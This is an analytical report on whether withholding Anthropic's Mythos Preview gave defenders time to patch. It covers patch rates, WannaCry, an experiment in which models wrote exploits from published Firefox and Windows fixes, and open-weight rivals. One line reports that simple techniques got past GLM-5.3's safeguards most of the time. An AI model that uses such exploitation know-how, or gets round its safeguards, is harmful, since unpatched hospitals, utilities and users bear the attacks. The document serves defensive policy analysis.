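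That 96% is inflated because the comparison excludes findings that Anthropic doesn't plan to report and prioritizes those that look serious after review. Anthropic published a less selective figure in May. Of 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed that 62% were real and at least high in severity.

This also affects the figure of 75 fixes out of 530. About a third of the 530 had gone to maintainers unreviewed, so only Claude had rated their severity. Probably fewer than 455 truly serious flaws were waiting for a fix on 22 May, and the share fixed was a little higher than 14%.

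#### Anthropic's response

Anthropic does not seem to have answered the audit directly. Poireault (2026) asked the company for comment for *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* but had received none by publication on 11 November. Anthropic's glossary does address one of VulnCheck's complaints, that the proportion of findings confirmed as real rose from 90.8% to 94.2% while withdrawals and duplicates accumulated. The percentage covers only findings that the firms reviewed, and it deliberately includes known flaws and ones that maintainers decline to fix. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

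VulnCheck sells a competing source of information about which flaws matter, and its posts end with an advertisement for it. Its counts closely match Anthropic's pages. Its conclusions are weaker, including its argument that the danger was exaggerated because attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, one of them the Ghost flaw. A low number would also be expected if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

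### Companies that repair their own code

A company can fix flaws in its own product without waiting for an outside maintainer. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6. That is almost three times as many fixes as Anthropic had counted across all 281 open-source projects on its dashboard. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla employs people to work on it.

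The other figures in Anthropic's May update are harder to use:

- Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but the update doesn't give the number it fixed.
- Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into its latest release.
- Microsoft expected its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time".
- Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

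None of these companies' figures separates what Mythos Preview found from what the company would have found anyway.

Claude Security is an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, companies used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 100 a day. That is more than thirty times the rate at which open-source maintainers were fixing the flaws on the dashboard. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that these companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

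But the customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, so their 2,100 fixes are not a benefit of early access to Mythos Preview. The fixes show how quickly an organization can repair code it controls. They would count as a benefit of the delay only if holding back the stronger model gave those companies time that attackers would otherwise have used. Anthropic does not give the severity of the bugs, so some may resemble the minor ones at curl.

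Anthropic said that by June many Glasswing partners were also using Mythos Preview to write patches. It said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

### The report that did not appear

The biggest unknown is how many of the partners' flaws had a fix by 9 June. Anthropic's figure of more than ten thousand serious flaws counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. If the partners had fixed only a tenth of them, they would have made more than 1,000 fixes, several times the total for all the open-source projects on the dashboard. If they had fixed half, the open-source backlog would be a minor part of the overall result. The information published so far is not enough to tell which is closer to the truth.

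There were good reasons to withhold details in May. Companies don't want to describe flaws that their customers haven't yet patched, and Anthropic promised much more detail once the fixes were widely installed. Critics were still impatient. The day before the delay ended, Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch, and he called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem.

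VulnCheck had expected a public summary report from Anthropic around July 2026, but none seems to have appeared. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published in August, says Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time to find and fix vulnerabilities", but doesn't give the number they fixed. The October announcements and the November dashboard don't give the number of partners' fixes either.

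Even a full count of fixes would not show how many the delay produced, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone on 7 April, Mozilla could still have scanned Firefox, and thousands of companies outside the programme could have scanned their own code. But they would have had to fix flaws before attackers with the same model exploited them, and volunteer maintainers would have received reports from many more sources.

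The estimate of 150 fixes for open-source software should improve as the disclosure periods end, because Anthropic publishes the date of the fix with each flaw it reveals. Anyone will then be able to count the fixes that maintainers released between 7 April and 9 June. There is no similar record for the partners' own products, where most of the benefit probably lies.

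## Systems that are patched late or never

The fixes that maintainers wrote in 2026 protect only the machines whose owners install them, and some owners never will. The share never patched is at most about 9% for KEV flaws on scanned machines, but it could be higher for equipment that scanning firms rarely get to examine. Makers of specialized equipment don't always let customers run security software on it, and *To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) reports that running such software can void the warranty.

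### What stops owners from patching

Industrial controllers are rugged computers that run pumps, turbines and production lines. Updating one usually means stopping the process it controls, so owners wait for a planned shutdown and test the update beforehand. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) reports 68,243 industrial devices that anyone could reach, found with Shodan, a service that scans the whole internet. About 1,200 were Rockwell controllers of a single model with a flaw that lets an attacker run code on them. That flaw had been public for more than seven years, since January 2018. About half of the Siemens controllers whose firmware (built-in software) Rodda and Mavroudis checked were also unpatched. They could only guess at the owners' reasons, but suggest downtime and a fear that updates will break something. Some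 of the devices were probably decoys that researchers had set up to study attackers.

Patching wouldn't make all of this equipment safe. Modbus, the most common industrial protocol in the scan, doesn't check who sent a command, so an attacker who can reach a Modbus device can send it commands without exploiting a flaw. In 2024, malware called FrostyGoop used Modbus commands to turn off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings.

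Patients hold hospitals responsible for the security of medical devices, but manufacturers control the software and often take little interest after the sale. *Securing the Internet of Medical Things (IoMT)* (2025) lists further obstacles. Most hospitals don't connect their devices directly to the internet to fetch updates, many older devices can't check that an update is genuine, and installing one may interrupt a patient's treatment. According to guidance from NHS Digital, which ran computer systems for England's National Health Service (NHS), patching a medical device can take three months after the fix comes out. A hospital on that schedule would still be exposed at the end of a 63-day delay. Many are far slower. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (2026), a study of medical-imaging servers on the open internet, found 700 installations still running versions with a flaw from 2022.

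ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes Verizon's 2025 report as finding that organizations had fully patched 54% of the flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as routers and firewalls, compared with the 38% Verizon recorded for all KEV flaws at about the same time. But the longest waits come before owners have anything to install. Manufacturers build firmware partly from open-source components, and owners can't replace a flawed component until the manufacturer issues new firmware.

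After Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, owners of ordinary web servers could update quickly. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025), owners of firewall managers and industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the manufacturer's update, which never came if the manufacturer had gone out of business. *AutoFirm* (2024), a study of firmware in internet-connected devices, measured the time from the discovery of a flaw to the release of firmware that still contained it. It reports a gap of almost 11 years for two router makers, Trendnet and Netgear.

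Unsupported products are the clearest examples of systems that are never patched. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (Huff, Gandu and Novák, 2025) reports that 11% of the flaws in the KEV catalog had no advisory from the maker, typically because support had ended. An unsupported product can also delay patches to the systems connected to it. *A Grounded Theory of the Role of Coordination* (2021) describes a healthcare organization with servers running Microsoft software from 2008. Its staff had to leave connected systems unpatched until someone upgraded the old servers or negotiated extra support for them.

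To patch a machine, its owner also has to know that it exists. The American credit agency Equifax patched a critical flaw in its web software within days of the flaw's announcement on 6 March 2017, but missed one application in an old part of its systems. Attackers got in through that application on 13 May, 68 days after the announcement, and stole records on about 148 million people. Equifax had relied on employees to remember which software each application used, although an audit years earlier had recommended an inventory.

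Equifax had a security team, but a small clinic or water utility may have nobody whose job includes installing fixes. In a British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. The share that actually update that quickly is probably higher, because a business whose computers update automatically has little need for a policy.

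### When attackers were scarce

Many organizations that patch slowly have escaped serious attacks so far. Murphy and Stone call them trailing-edge organizations, meaning ones that depend on old software, employ few security staff and install fixes late. Their explanation is economic. Until recently, an attack required a skilled person to choose the target, prepare the exploit and find a way around an unfamiliar network. Such people were scarce, partly because software companies paid well for the same skills and the risk of arrest deterred some of the rest. With so many vulnerable companies to choose from, attackers left most of them alone, and spending little on security could even look sensible.

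Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove this protection. If a model does most of the work, an attack costs little, so even a target that offers little gain becomes worth attacking. People without training can take part. Investigators also lose many of the clues they use to recognize human attackers, such as working hours and reused code.

In the earlier model, cheaper attacks raise m, the rate at which attackers reach an open machine. If attackers would reach a particular clinic once in ten years on average, and the clinic never patches, its risk in any one year is about 10%. If the average wait falls to 100 days, that risk rises to 97%. A clinic that patches after two weeks faces a risk of 13% even at the faster rate.

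The argument was a forecast when it appeared in August 2025. Its main premise, that attacks are scarce because attackers are scarce, is an inference from the large number of vulnerable companies. Attackers may instead be holding back to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that such restraint would be hard to sustain once many more people can attack. They accept that AI will help defenders too, and think it could have found Equifax's forgotten application. But each company would have to adapt the tools to its own systems, which is difficult for organizations that already can't staff their security teams.

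Industrial equipment may keep some of the old protection for longer. David Mussington, a former CISA official, wrote in HSToday's *Mythos Exposes a Bigger Problem in Critical Infrastructure Cyber Defense* in spring 2026 that leading AI models completed an average of 1.3 of seven steps in realistic attacks on industrial control systems. He attributed the low average to a lack of training data on industrial protocols and expected the gap to close.

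The gap may not protect industrial sites much, because they run a lot of ordinary software. Huff and colleagues classified only two entries in the KEV catalog as industrial control software, but estimated that 65% of the catalog could plausibly be present at an industrial site, in products such as Windows, web browsers and firewalls. The estimate is rough because they used a language model to sort the products.

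### WannaCry and a 59-day head start

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 comes close to a real test of a two-month head start. WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, and it spread from machine to machine by itself. It exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing that the US National Security Agency had known about for years before hackers leaked the exploit. Microsoft released a fix 59 days before the attack, according to *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026).

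| Days after the fix | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 March | Microsoft publishes the fix |
| 3 | 17 March | NHS Digital asks English hospitals to install it |
| About 30 | Mid-April | A working exploit becomes public |
| 45 | 28 April | NHS Digital repeats its request |
| 59 | 12 May | WannaCry spreads worldwide |

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. Murphy and Stone put the economic losses at over $4 billion, although victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) describes the effect on the NHS in England, which was not specifically targeted. The attack locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services) and at 595 family doctors' practices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but were disrupted because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution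 or shared data with a trust that had done so. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere.

The attack was stopped by luck rather than by patching. WannaCry tried to contact a certain web address before locking a machine, and stopped if it got an answer. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins registered that address on the evening of 12 May. Over the next four months, NHS bodies found 92 more organizations with machines trying to contact it. Some of that traffic may have been security checks, but some probably came from infected machines that would have been locked if Hutchins had not registered the address.

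WannaCry showed that enough machines can remain open after two months of patching to allow a disaster. The two months may still have reduced the damage, but nobody knows how many machines the same attack would have reached on day 0. On the fitted KEV curve, about a quarter of machines are still open on day 59, which would give a self-spreading program plenty of targets. The earlier model leaves out damage like the disruption at uninfected trusts because it treats each machine's risk separately.

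Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the March fix. More time might have helped them, though the Department of Health had no way of checking whether trusts had acted on the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The infected trusts tended to be large. Some trusts told the auditors that mergers had left them with many versions of Windows, and the attack could spread further in a big network.

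A minority of the infected devices ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing fixes. The government had told trusts in 2014 to plan their move away from XP by April 2015, yet about 5% of NHS computers and equipment still used it in May 2017. Some copies were built into MRI scanners that only the vendor could update. Microsoft published a fix for XP immediately after the attack, so an abandoned product can sometimes still get a fix if its maker is willing.

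### Protection without a patch

Sceptics are right that delaying a model's release will not get a machine patched if no fix will ever come. But owners can protect such a machine in other ways, which also take time, so a delay can still help.

Isolation is the most widely useful protection for systems that are patched late or never. The National Audit Office found that managing the firewalls between NHS networks and the internet would have kept WannaCry out, whether or not an organization had patched. NHS trusts could also have cut their Windows XP devices off from the rest of the network, but hospital staff can't send images from an isolated scanner to doctors in the usual way.

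Owners get little guidance on alternatives to patching. Huff and colleagues found that makers offered a specific alternative for only 13% of KEV flaws. They then derived 252 measures, covering 198 flaws, from descriptions of how the attacks work. The most common was to divide a network into separate zones. The researchers' ratings of how well each measure would work are estimates. Rodda and Mavroudis say that once an attacker gets through the outer barrier, the equipment behind it is defenceless. Many owners are also connecting more equipment. In a survey Rodda and Mavroudis cite, 54% of businesses had set up remote access to industrial systems by 2024, up from 40% in 2022.

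An owner can isolate a machine without knowing which flaws it has, so isolation doesn't have to wait for an AI model to find the flaws or for a maintainer to fix them. The owner could therefore have isolated the machine years ago, and a release delay helps only if the announcement prompts the owner to start.

Network and cloud providers can block traffic that carries a known attack before it reaches an unpatched machine, which protects customers even if they do nothing. A single rule may cover thousands of customers. Someone has to understand the flaw before writing the rule, so delaying a model's release is useful if the people who find the flaw share details with providers before attackers have them. Filtering doesn't stop an attack that starts inside the customer's own network.

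Replacing unsupported software is a more lasting fix, but it takes longer. In July 2017, after WannaCry, the Department of Health gave local bodies until April 2018 to move off unsupported software or actively manage it. That was about nine months, compared with nine weeks for the Mythos delay. Just Security suggests that many schools, hospitals and utilities may move to cloud services run by companies with early access to powerful models. The provider would then install the fixes, but many organizations would depend on a few companies, and a water utility can't move its pump controllers to the cloud.

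If maintainers repair a shared library during a delay, devices later built with the repaired version also won't have that flaw. *AutoFirm* reports that manufacturers take an average of 1.34 years to update a vulnerable library, nearly eight times the length of the nine-week Mythos delay. Getting the fix nine weeks sooner therefore helps new devices only slightly, and it doesn't help old devices that no longer get updates.

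### What owners did during the 2026 delay

Officials recommended several of these measures while Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview. On 1 May, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to replace products that no longer receive updates or bring them back into support, especially internet-facing ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* reports that the agency expected AI to produce a surge of fixes.

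Four days later CISA launched CI Fortify, which asks operators of critical infrastructure to prepare to cut vital equipment off from business and outside networks. The American Hospital Association (2026) told hospitals that the programme's stated purpose was to keep essential services running during geopolitical conflict, so it shouldn't be credited to the Mythos announcement. The programme isn't binding, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). On 28 July, seven weeks after the delay had ended, CISA (2026) and its partners published guidance on isolating vital systems.

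Evidence that owners acted is harder to find. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* compared scans of medical-imaging servers, including one in April 2026 and another in May. Among the servers that remained reachable, 87 showed signs of a software update, most often one that followed the publication of a new flaw. The researchers had reported problems between the April and May scans, so the updates are weak evidence of any effect from the delay. The updates also don't show whether hospitals isolated anything. A server that disappeared between scans might have been moved behind a firewall or just switched off.

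Amazon, Google and Microsoft were Glasswing partners with large cloud businesses, and could have filtered attacks for their customers. Neither the official advice nor the hospital scans can show whether they did.

Mussington complained that Glasswing left out small water utilities, rural electricity cooperatives and regional hospitals, which run physical equipment without security teams to protect it. Anthropic expanded Glasswing to some suppliers of power, water and health care in June, in the last week of the delay. Ee and Kraprayoon proposed sending engineers to organizations of this kind that same week.

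## How fast attackers exploit a published fix

Anyone who reads a published fix can learn where the flaw was. If the fix adds a check on password length, a reader can infer that the old version accepted passwords of any length and look for the harm an overlong one might do. The maker can't show the fix only to honest owners, because attackers can download the update too. With open-source software, attackers often see the fix before owners can install it, because developers may add the corrected code to a public repository days or weeks before they package it in a release.

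Every flaw fixed during a head start therefore becomes an N-day, including the hundreds that Mozilla and other maintainers had fixed by late May 2026. The danger to owners who are slow to patch depends on how quickly attackers can turn a fix into a working attack and whether they need the withheld model to do it.

### Anthropic's N-day experiment

On 8 June 2026, the day before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic published a test of both questions. Xiao and colleagues gave Claude models the fixes for recent flaws in Firefox and Windows and timed how long each model took to write an exploit. Besides Mythos Preview, they tested several models that were already public, with the safeguards turned off.

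The Firefox test used 18 fixes to the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. For each fix, a model received the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the change. The researchers removed the test Mozilla's developers had written to check the fix, and the models had no internet access. A model first had to make the old engine crash in a way that the repaired one did not, which proved it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file the engine should not be able to reach. Each model had three attempts at each stage.

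For Windows, the researchers chose 21 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The flaws were from January and February 2026, too late for any of the models to have seen them in training. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled program before and after the fix, along with the output of standard analysis tools and Microsoft's short public description. To count as successful, an exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

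| | Opus 4.8 (public) | Mythos Preview (withheld) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashes, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashes, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: working exploits | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Half of the 18 fixes had been in Mozilla's public code for 19 days or more before a Firefox release included them. No owner could have installed them during that time, and the remediation curves described earlier do not include this exposure. Mozilla has since moved its smaller releases from monthly to roughly weekly.

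The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Xiao and colleagues compare how quickly they were built with the schedule of Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that installs updates across an organization's computers in stages. Autopatch typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of the computers and forces a restart only on day 11. They estimate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before the first computer received the update. Even so, that schedule is much faster than the fitted KEV curve, on which 67% of machines are still vulnerable after a week.

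Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 13 of those 14 and a full exploit for one rated "unlikely". Owners who use the ratings to decide which fixes to install first would have left these until later.

The public models were much closer to Mythos Preview at finding flaws than at exploiting them. The number of Firefox crashes rose from 2 with Opus 4.5 to 11 with Opus 4.8, compared with 14 for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 was less reliable, though, and in a separate run of 50 attempts per flaw, it succeeded every time on one flaw, compared with seven for Mythos Preview. A skilled attacker could therefore already use a public model for much of the search and write the rest of the exploit by hand. Withholding Mythos Preview hindered people without that skill more.

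Several features of the test make an attack look quicker or easier than it would be:

- The researchers tested Firefox's engine on its own. An attack on the full browser would also have to defeat its other defences.
- All the Windows flaws were local, so an attacker would already need to be running a program on the machine.
- The models knew that each change was a security fix. An attacker watching Mozilla's repository would have to pick those changes out from ordinary ones.
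- The times count the fastest of three attempts and assume that work on every flaw starts at once. For Windows they also leave out about two hours of preparation.

Besides writing the exploit, attackers have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. On the other hand, each attempt had a fixed budget, so more money might have produced more exploits. The results are hard to dispute because the researchers tested every exploit against the vulnerable software.

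Even if the remaining steps took an attacker a week, most owners on the KEV curve would still not have applied the fix. The experiment measured only what a model can do in a laboratory, so evidence of how attackers behave has to come from records of real attacks.

### What a negative time to exploit means

The best-known field statistic is the mean time to exploit published by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days for 2025. Mandiant counts from the release of the fix, so a negative number means that attackers used the flaw before a fix existed. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the mean as 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. It was 32 days in 2021 and 2022 and five days in 2023.

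The mean combines zero-days with N-days, so a mean of minus seven days doesn't show that attackers now exploit a typical flaw a week before its fix comes out, or that patching is always too late. Suppose attackers exploited seven of ten flaws 20 days before the fix, and the other three 10, 20 and 40 days after it. The mean would be minus seven days, but owners would have had at least ten days to install each of the three fixes that came out before exploitation.

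The sign of the mean doesn't show whether attackers first exploited more flaws before or after the fix. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives Mandiant's breakdown for 2023, which covers 138 exploited flaws. Attackers had used 97 of them (70%) as zero-days, but the mean was still positive, at five days, because late attacks on a few of the others pulled it up. The mean can also fall without anyone writing exploits faster, if zero-days make up more of the sample or attackers use them for longer before anyone notices.

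A negative mean shows that prompt patching often can't protect the first victims, but the number of known zero-days has not risen sharply. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 from 2025, within the range of 60 to 100 a year it has seen over the past five years. These counts include only zero-days that somebody detected and disclosed.

Patching still helps after a zero-day attack, because other attackers follow. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server before the fix in July 2025, and three more used it afterwards. Similarly, North Korean hackers used a flaw in Adobe's Flash Player from September 2017. Russian hackers started using it within eight days of its disclosure in 2018, and criminals did so within about a month.

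#### N-days on their own

Figures for N-days, flaws first exploited after a fix is released, apply to the flaws that defenders find and fix during a head start, unless attackers already knew about them. Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan (2020), in *Think Fast*, examined 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019. Attackers first exploited 42% of them, about 25, after the fix. They exploited 12% of the 60 within a week of the fix and another 15% within a month, about 16 flaws in total. Xiao and colleagues cite this Mandiant analysis as showing nearly the reverse, that 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to be exploited, but the original percentages don't support that.

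Mandiant's 2023 data are similar. Attackers were most likely to exploit an N-day within a month of the fix, and nearly all the N-days in the sample were first exploited within six months. So human attackers were already quick to exploit the flaws they chose. Mythos Preview lets one person work through more fixes, with less skill.

An AI model could also speed up attacks on flaws that are hard to exploit. In 2023, attackers quickly exploited a simple mistake in a payment plug-in for WordPress, the website software. They took much longer to exploit a flaw in Fortinet's network equipment, although public exploits were available straight away. Mandiant attributes the difference to the work needed to get past the equipment's built-in protections. In the Windows test, Mythos Preview got past similar protections for eight flaws. Owners of products that are hard to attack may therefore lose more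 of their time to install a fix than the average suggests.

These studies all measure the time to the first known attack, but most machines are not attacked that soon. An older volume of Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction* found that exploitation took about two and a half months to spread to half of the organizations that were eventually targeted. VulnCheck's *2026 Exploit Intelligence Report* found that by the end of 2025, attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws published that year.

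### Exploitation during the first half of 2026

VulnCheck keeps its own list of exploited flaws, which is broader than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 884 flaws with their first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Attackers had exploited 29% of them on or before the day each flaw appeared in the CVE register, up from 23.6% in 2024.

Not all of these are zero-days, because the timing is measured from the CVE entry, which may be published on the same day as the fix or later. VulnCheck itself published the entries for 81 of the 884 flaws, and some of those may have been under attack before their entries were published, which would automatically put them in the early group. If all 81 were in that group, leaving them out would lower the share to about 22%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* reports the rise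 as an acceleration, whereas Garrity describes the timing as highly consistent with 2024.

The share fell back to 23% in the next six months. The table groups the counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026).

| From CVE publication to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 flaws) | January to June 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
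| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The median fell from 120 days for the 2025 flaws to 80 for the 2026 ones because flaws more than a year old made up less of the second group. Attackers had exploited 38% of the 2025 flaws and 39% of the 2026 ones by the end of the first month, so the lower median is little evidence of faster exploitation in the first weeks after a fix. The 1-to-31-day group grew from 9% to 15%, which could be an early sign of faster N-day exploitation. It could equally mean that CVE entries are appearing sooner, which would move flaws from the first row into the second.

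Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time until a flaw enters CISA's catalog. It reports that the mean fell from 61 days to 28.5 and the median from 8.5 days to 5. Mandiant's mean is negative, but both figures can be right because they have different starting points and endpoints.

### How many breaches begin with a flaw

Exploited flaws have become the most common way into an organization. Verizon found that 31% of the breaches in its 2026 study began with one, compared with 13% that began with stolen or misused credentials. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* reports that exploited flaws accounted for 20% a year earlier. The 31% figure is based on 19,905 breaches, leaving out those caused by employees' errors or misuse. By industry, it ranges from 20% in health care to 38% in manufacturing.

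Two security companies found similar shares in the cases they worked on, though those cases don't represent all organizations. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers investigations of targeted attacks, gives 32% for 2025. Rapid7 (2026) gives 38% for the first quarter of 2026.

The 31% includes zero-days, so faster patching could not have prevented all of those breaches. The figure also classifies breaches only by how attackers got in. If an attacker enters with a stolen password and then uses an unpatched Windows flaw to take full control, the breach is counted under stolen passwords, even though the missing patch made the damage worse. The local flaws in Anthropic's experiment are the kind attackers use after they get in.

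AI's part in these breaches is less clear. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the study, claims that AI is shrinking the time to exploit known flaws from months to hours. The figures in the study's summary are less dramatic, since most AI-assisted malware used techniques that attackers already knew well, and less than 2.5% used techniques with one known example or none. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Both data sets end before Mythos Preview existed.

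### What fast exploitation does to the value of a delay

Slow patching does more harm when attackers write exploits faster. On the fitted KEV curve, attackers who need 30 days to write an exploit find 34% of machines still unpatched when they finish, while attackers who need one day find 94%. If attackers can work that fast only with a withheld model, each week of delay keeps them at the slower pace while owners install fixes, so the experiment strengthens the case for delay.

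The delay also adds to the number of N-days available to attackers on the day it ends. The earlier calculation, which left 24% of machines open after 63 days, assumed a fix published on day 0. If maintainers publish fixes at an even pace throughout the delay, the average fix has had about a month to spread by release day, and 41% of machines are still open to it. For fixes published in the final week, 82% are still open. Fixes published early in a delay therefore protect many more people by its end than the same fixes published late.

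Publishing fixes is riskier if attackers already have other tools that can exploit a fix within a day. Owners who patch quickly still benefit, because the flaw is gone from their machines. Those who patch slowly may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, since attackers who did not know about it can now learn of it from the fix. The Ghost sites that attackers compromised eleven weeks after the fix were in this position. In many cases the fix probably just makes attacks possible sooner, because attackers with better models would eventually have found the flaw themselves. But an owner who was going to replace an old server next year might have done so before attackers found the flaw.

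In the experiment, the public model Opus 4.8 wrote two of the 18 possible Firefox exploits and none of the 21 for Windows, while the withheld model, Mythos Preview, wrote 16 across the two. People relying on a public Claude model to do all the work therefore mostly could not exploit a published fix, contrary to the sceptics' premise that attackers can do so without the withheld model. The premise was closer to true for experts, who could start from the crashes that Opus 4.8 produced.

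The VulnCheck records, which cover the whole delay, suggest that attackers did not exploit most of the new N-days. The number of newly published flaws grew by 45% from the previous six months, but the number newly exploited grew by only 10%. Of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Evidence of exploitation often surfaces months later, so the counts of exploited flaws will rise.

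VulnCheck reads these numbers as a sign of hype, but they also fit Murphy and Stone's argument that skilled attackers were scarce. If so, the fixes published in spring 2026 gave attackers opportunities that went unused for lack of skill, and a model that can write an exploit for $2,000 makes those opportunities usable. Fable 5's release did not necessarily do this, because the model has safeguards, so slow patchers may have until the head start ends to install the fixes.

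## How soon other models offer the same capability

A developer can keep its own model from attackers, but it can't stop another developer from releasing a similar one. The first substitute that attackers can use sets an upper limit on the head start. Counting days from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the length of the head start is

H = min(R₀, R₁, R₂, …)

Here R₀ is the first day attackers can use the delayed model, and every other R is the first day they can use a particular rival. A model with working safeguards doesn't count as usable. If a rival becomes usable on day 100, a delay of 200 days gives defenders no more time than a delay of 100.

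Open-weight models are the most likely substitutes, because anyone can download one, remove its safeguards and run it unobserved, and the developer can't take it back. In 2026 the strongest came from Chinese companies, including Z.ai (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi).

### Estimates of the open-weight lag

To measure the lag, researchers test an open model, look for the earlier closed model with about the same score, and count the months between the two releases. The UK's AI Security Institute did this in July in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. It was further behind on a longer test, The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.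 GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These results put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability comparable to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI (2026) combined many tests into one scale, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, raising a 50% chance of success to about 91%.

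Both results compare GLM-5.2 with models older than Mythos Preview. Some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen came in April, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI warned that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, did not fully match the best closed models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 flaws in the engine that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. It never reached the last stage of an exploit, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. However, it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do that, less than four months before Kimi K3's weights were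 due out. The lag therefore looks short if one success is enough and longer if the model has to succeed reliably.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find flaws, and the company announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the model scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5, and 54.4% on a test of exploiting flaws, well below Mythos 5's 78.0%.

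For the April delay, the fairer comparison is between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic withheld. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, describe Project Glasswing as a head start over attackers with similar models, and add that "those models have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the danger of Z.ai's models, but it was also conceding here that it had lost its lead.

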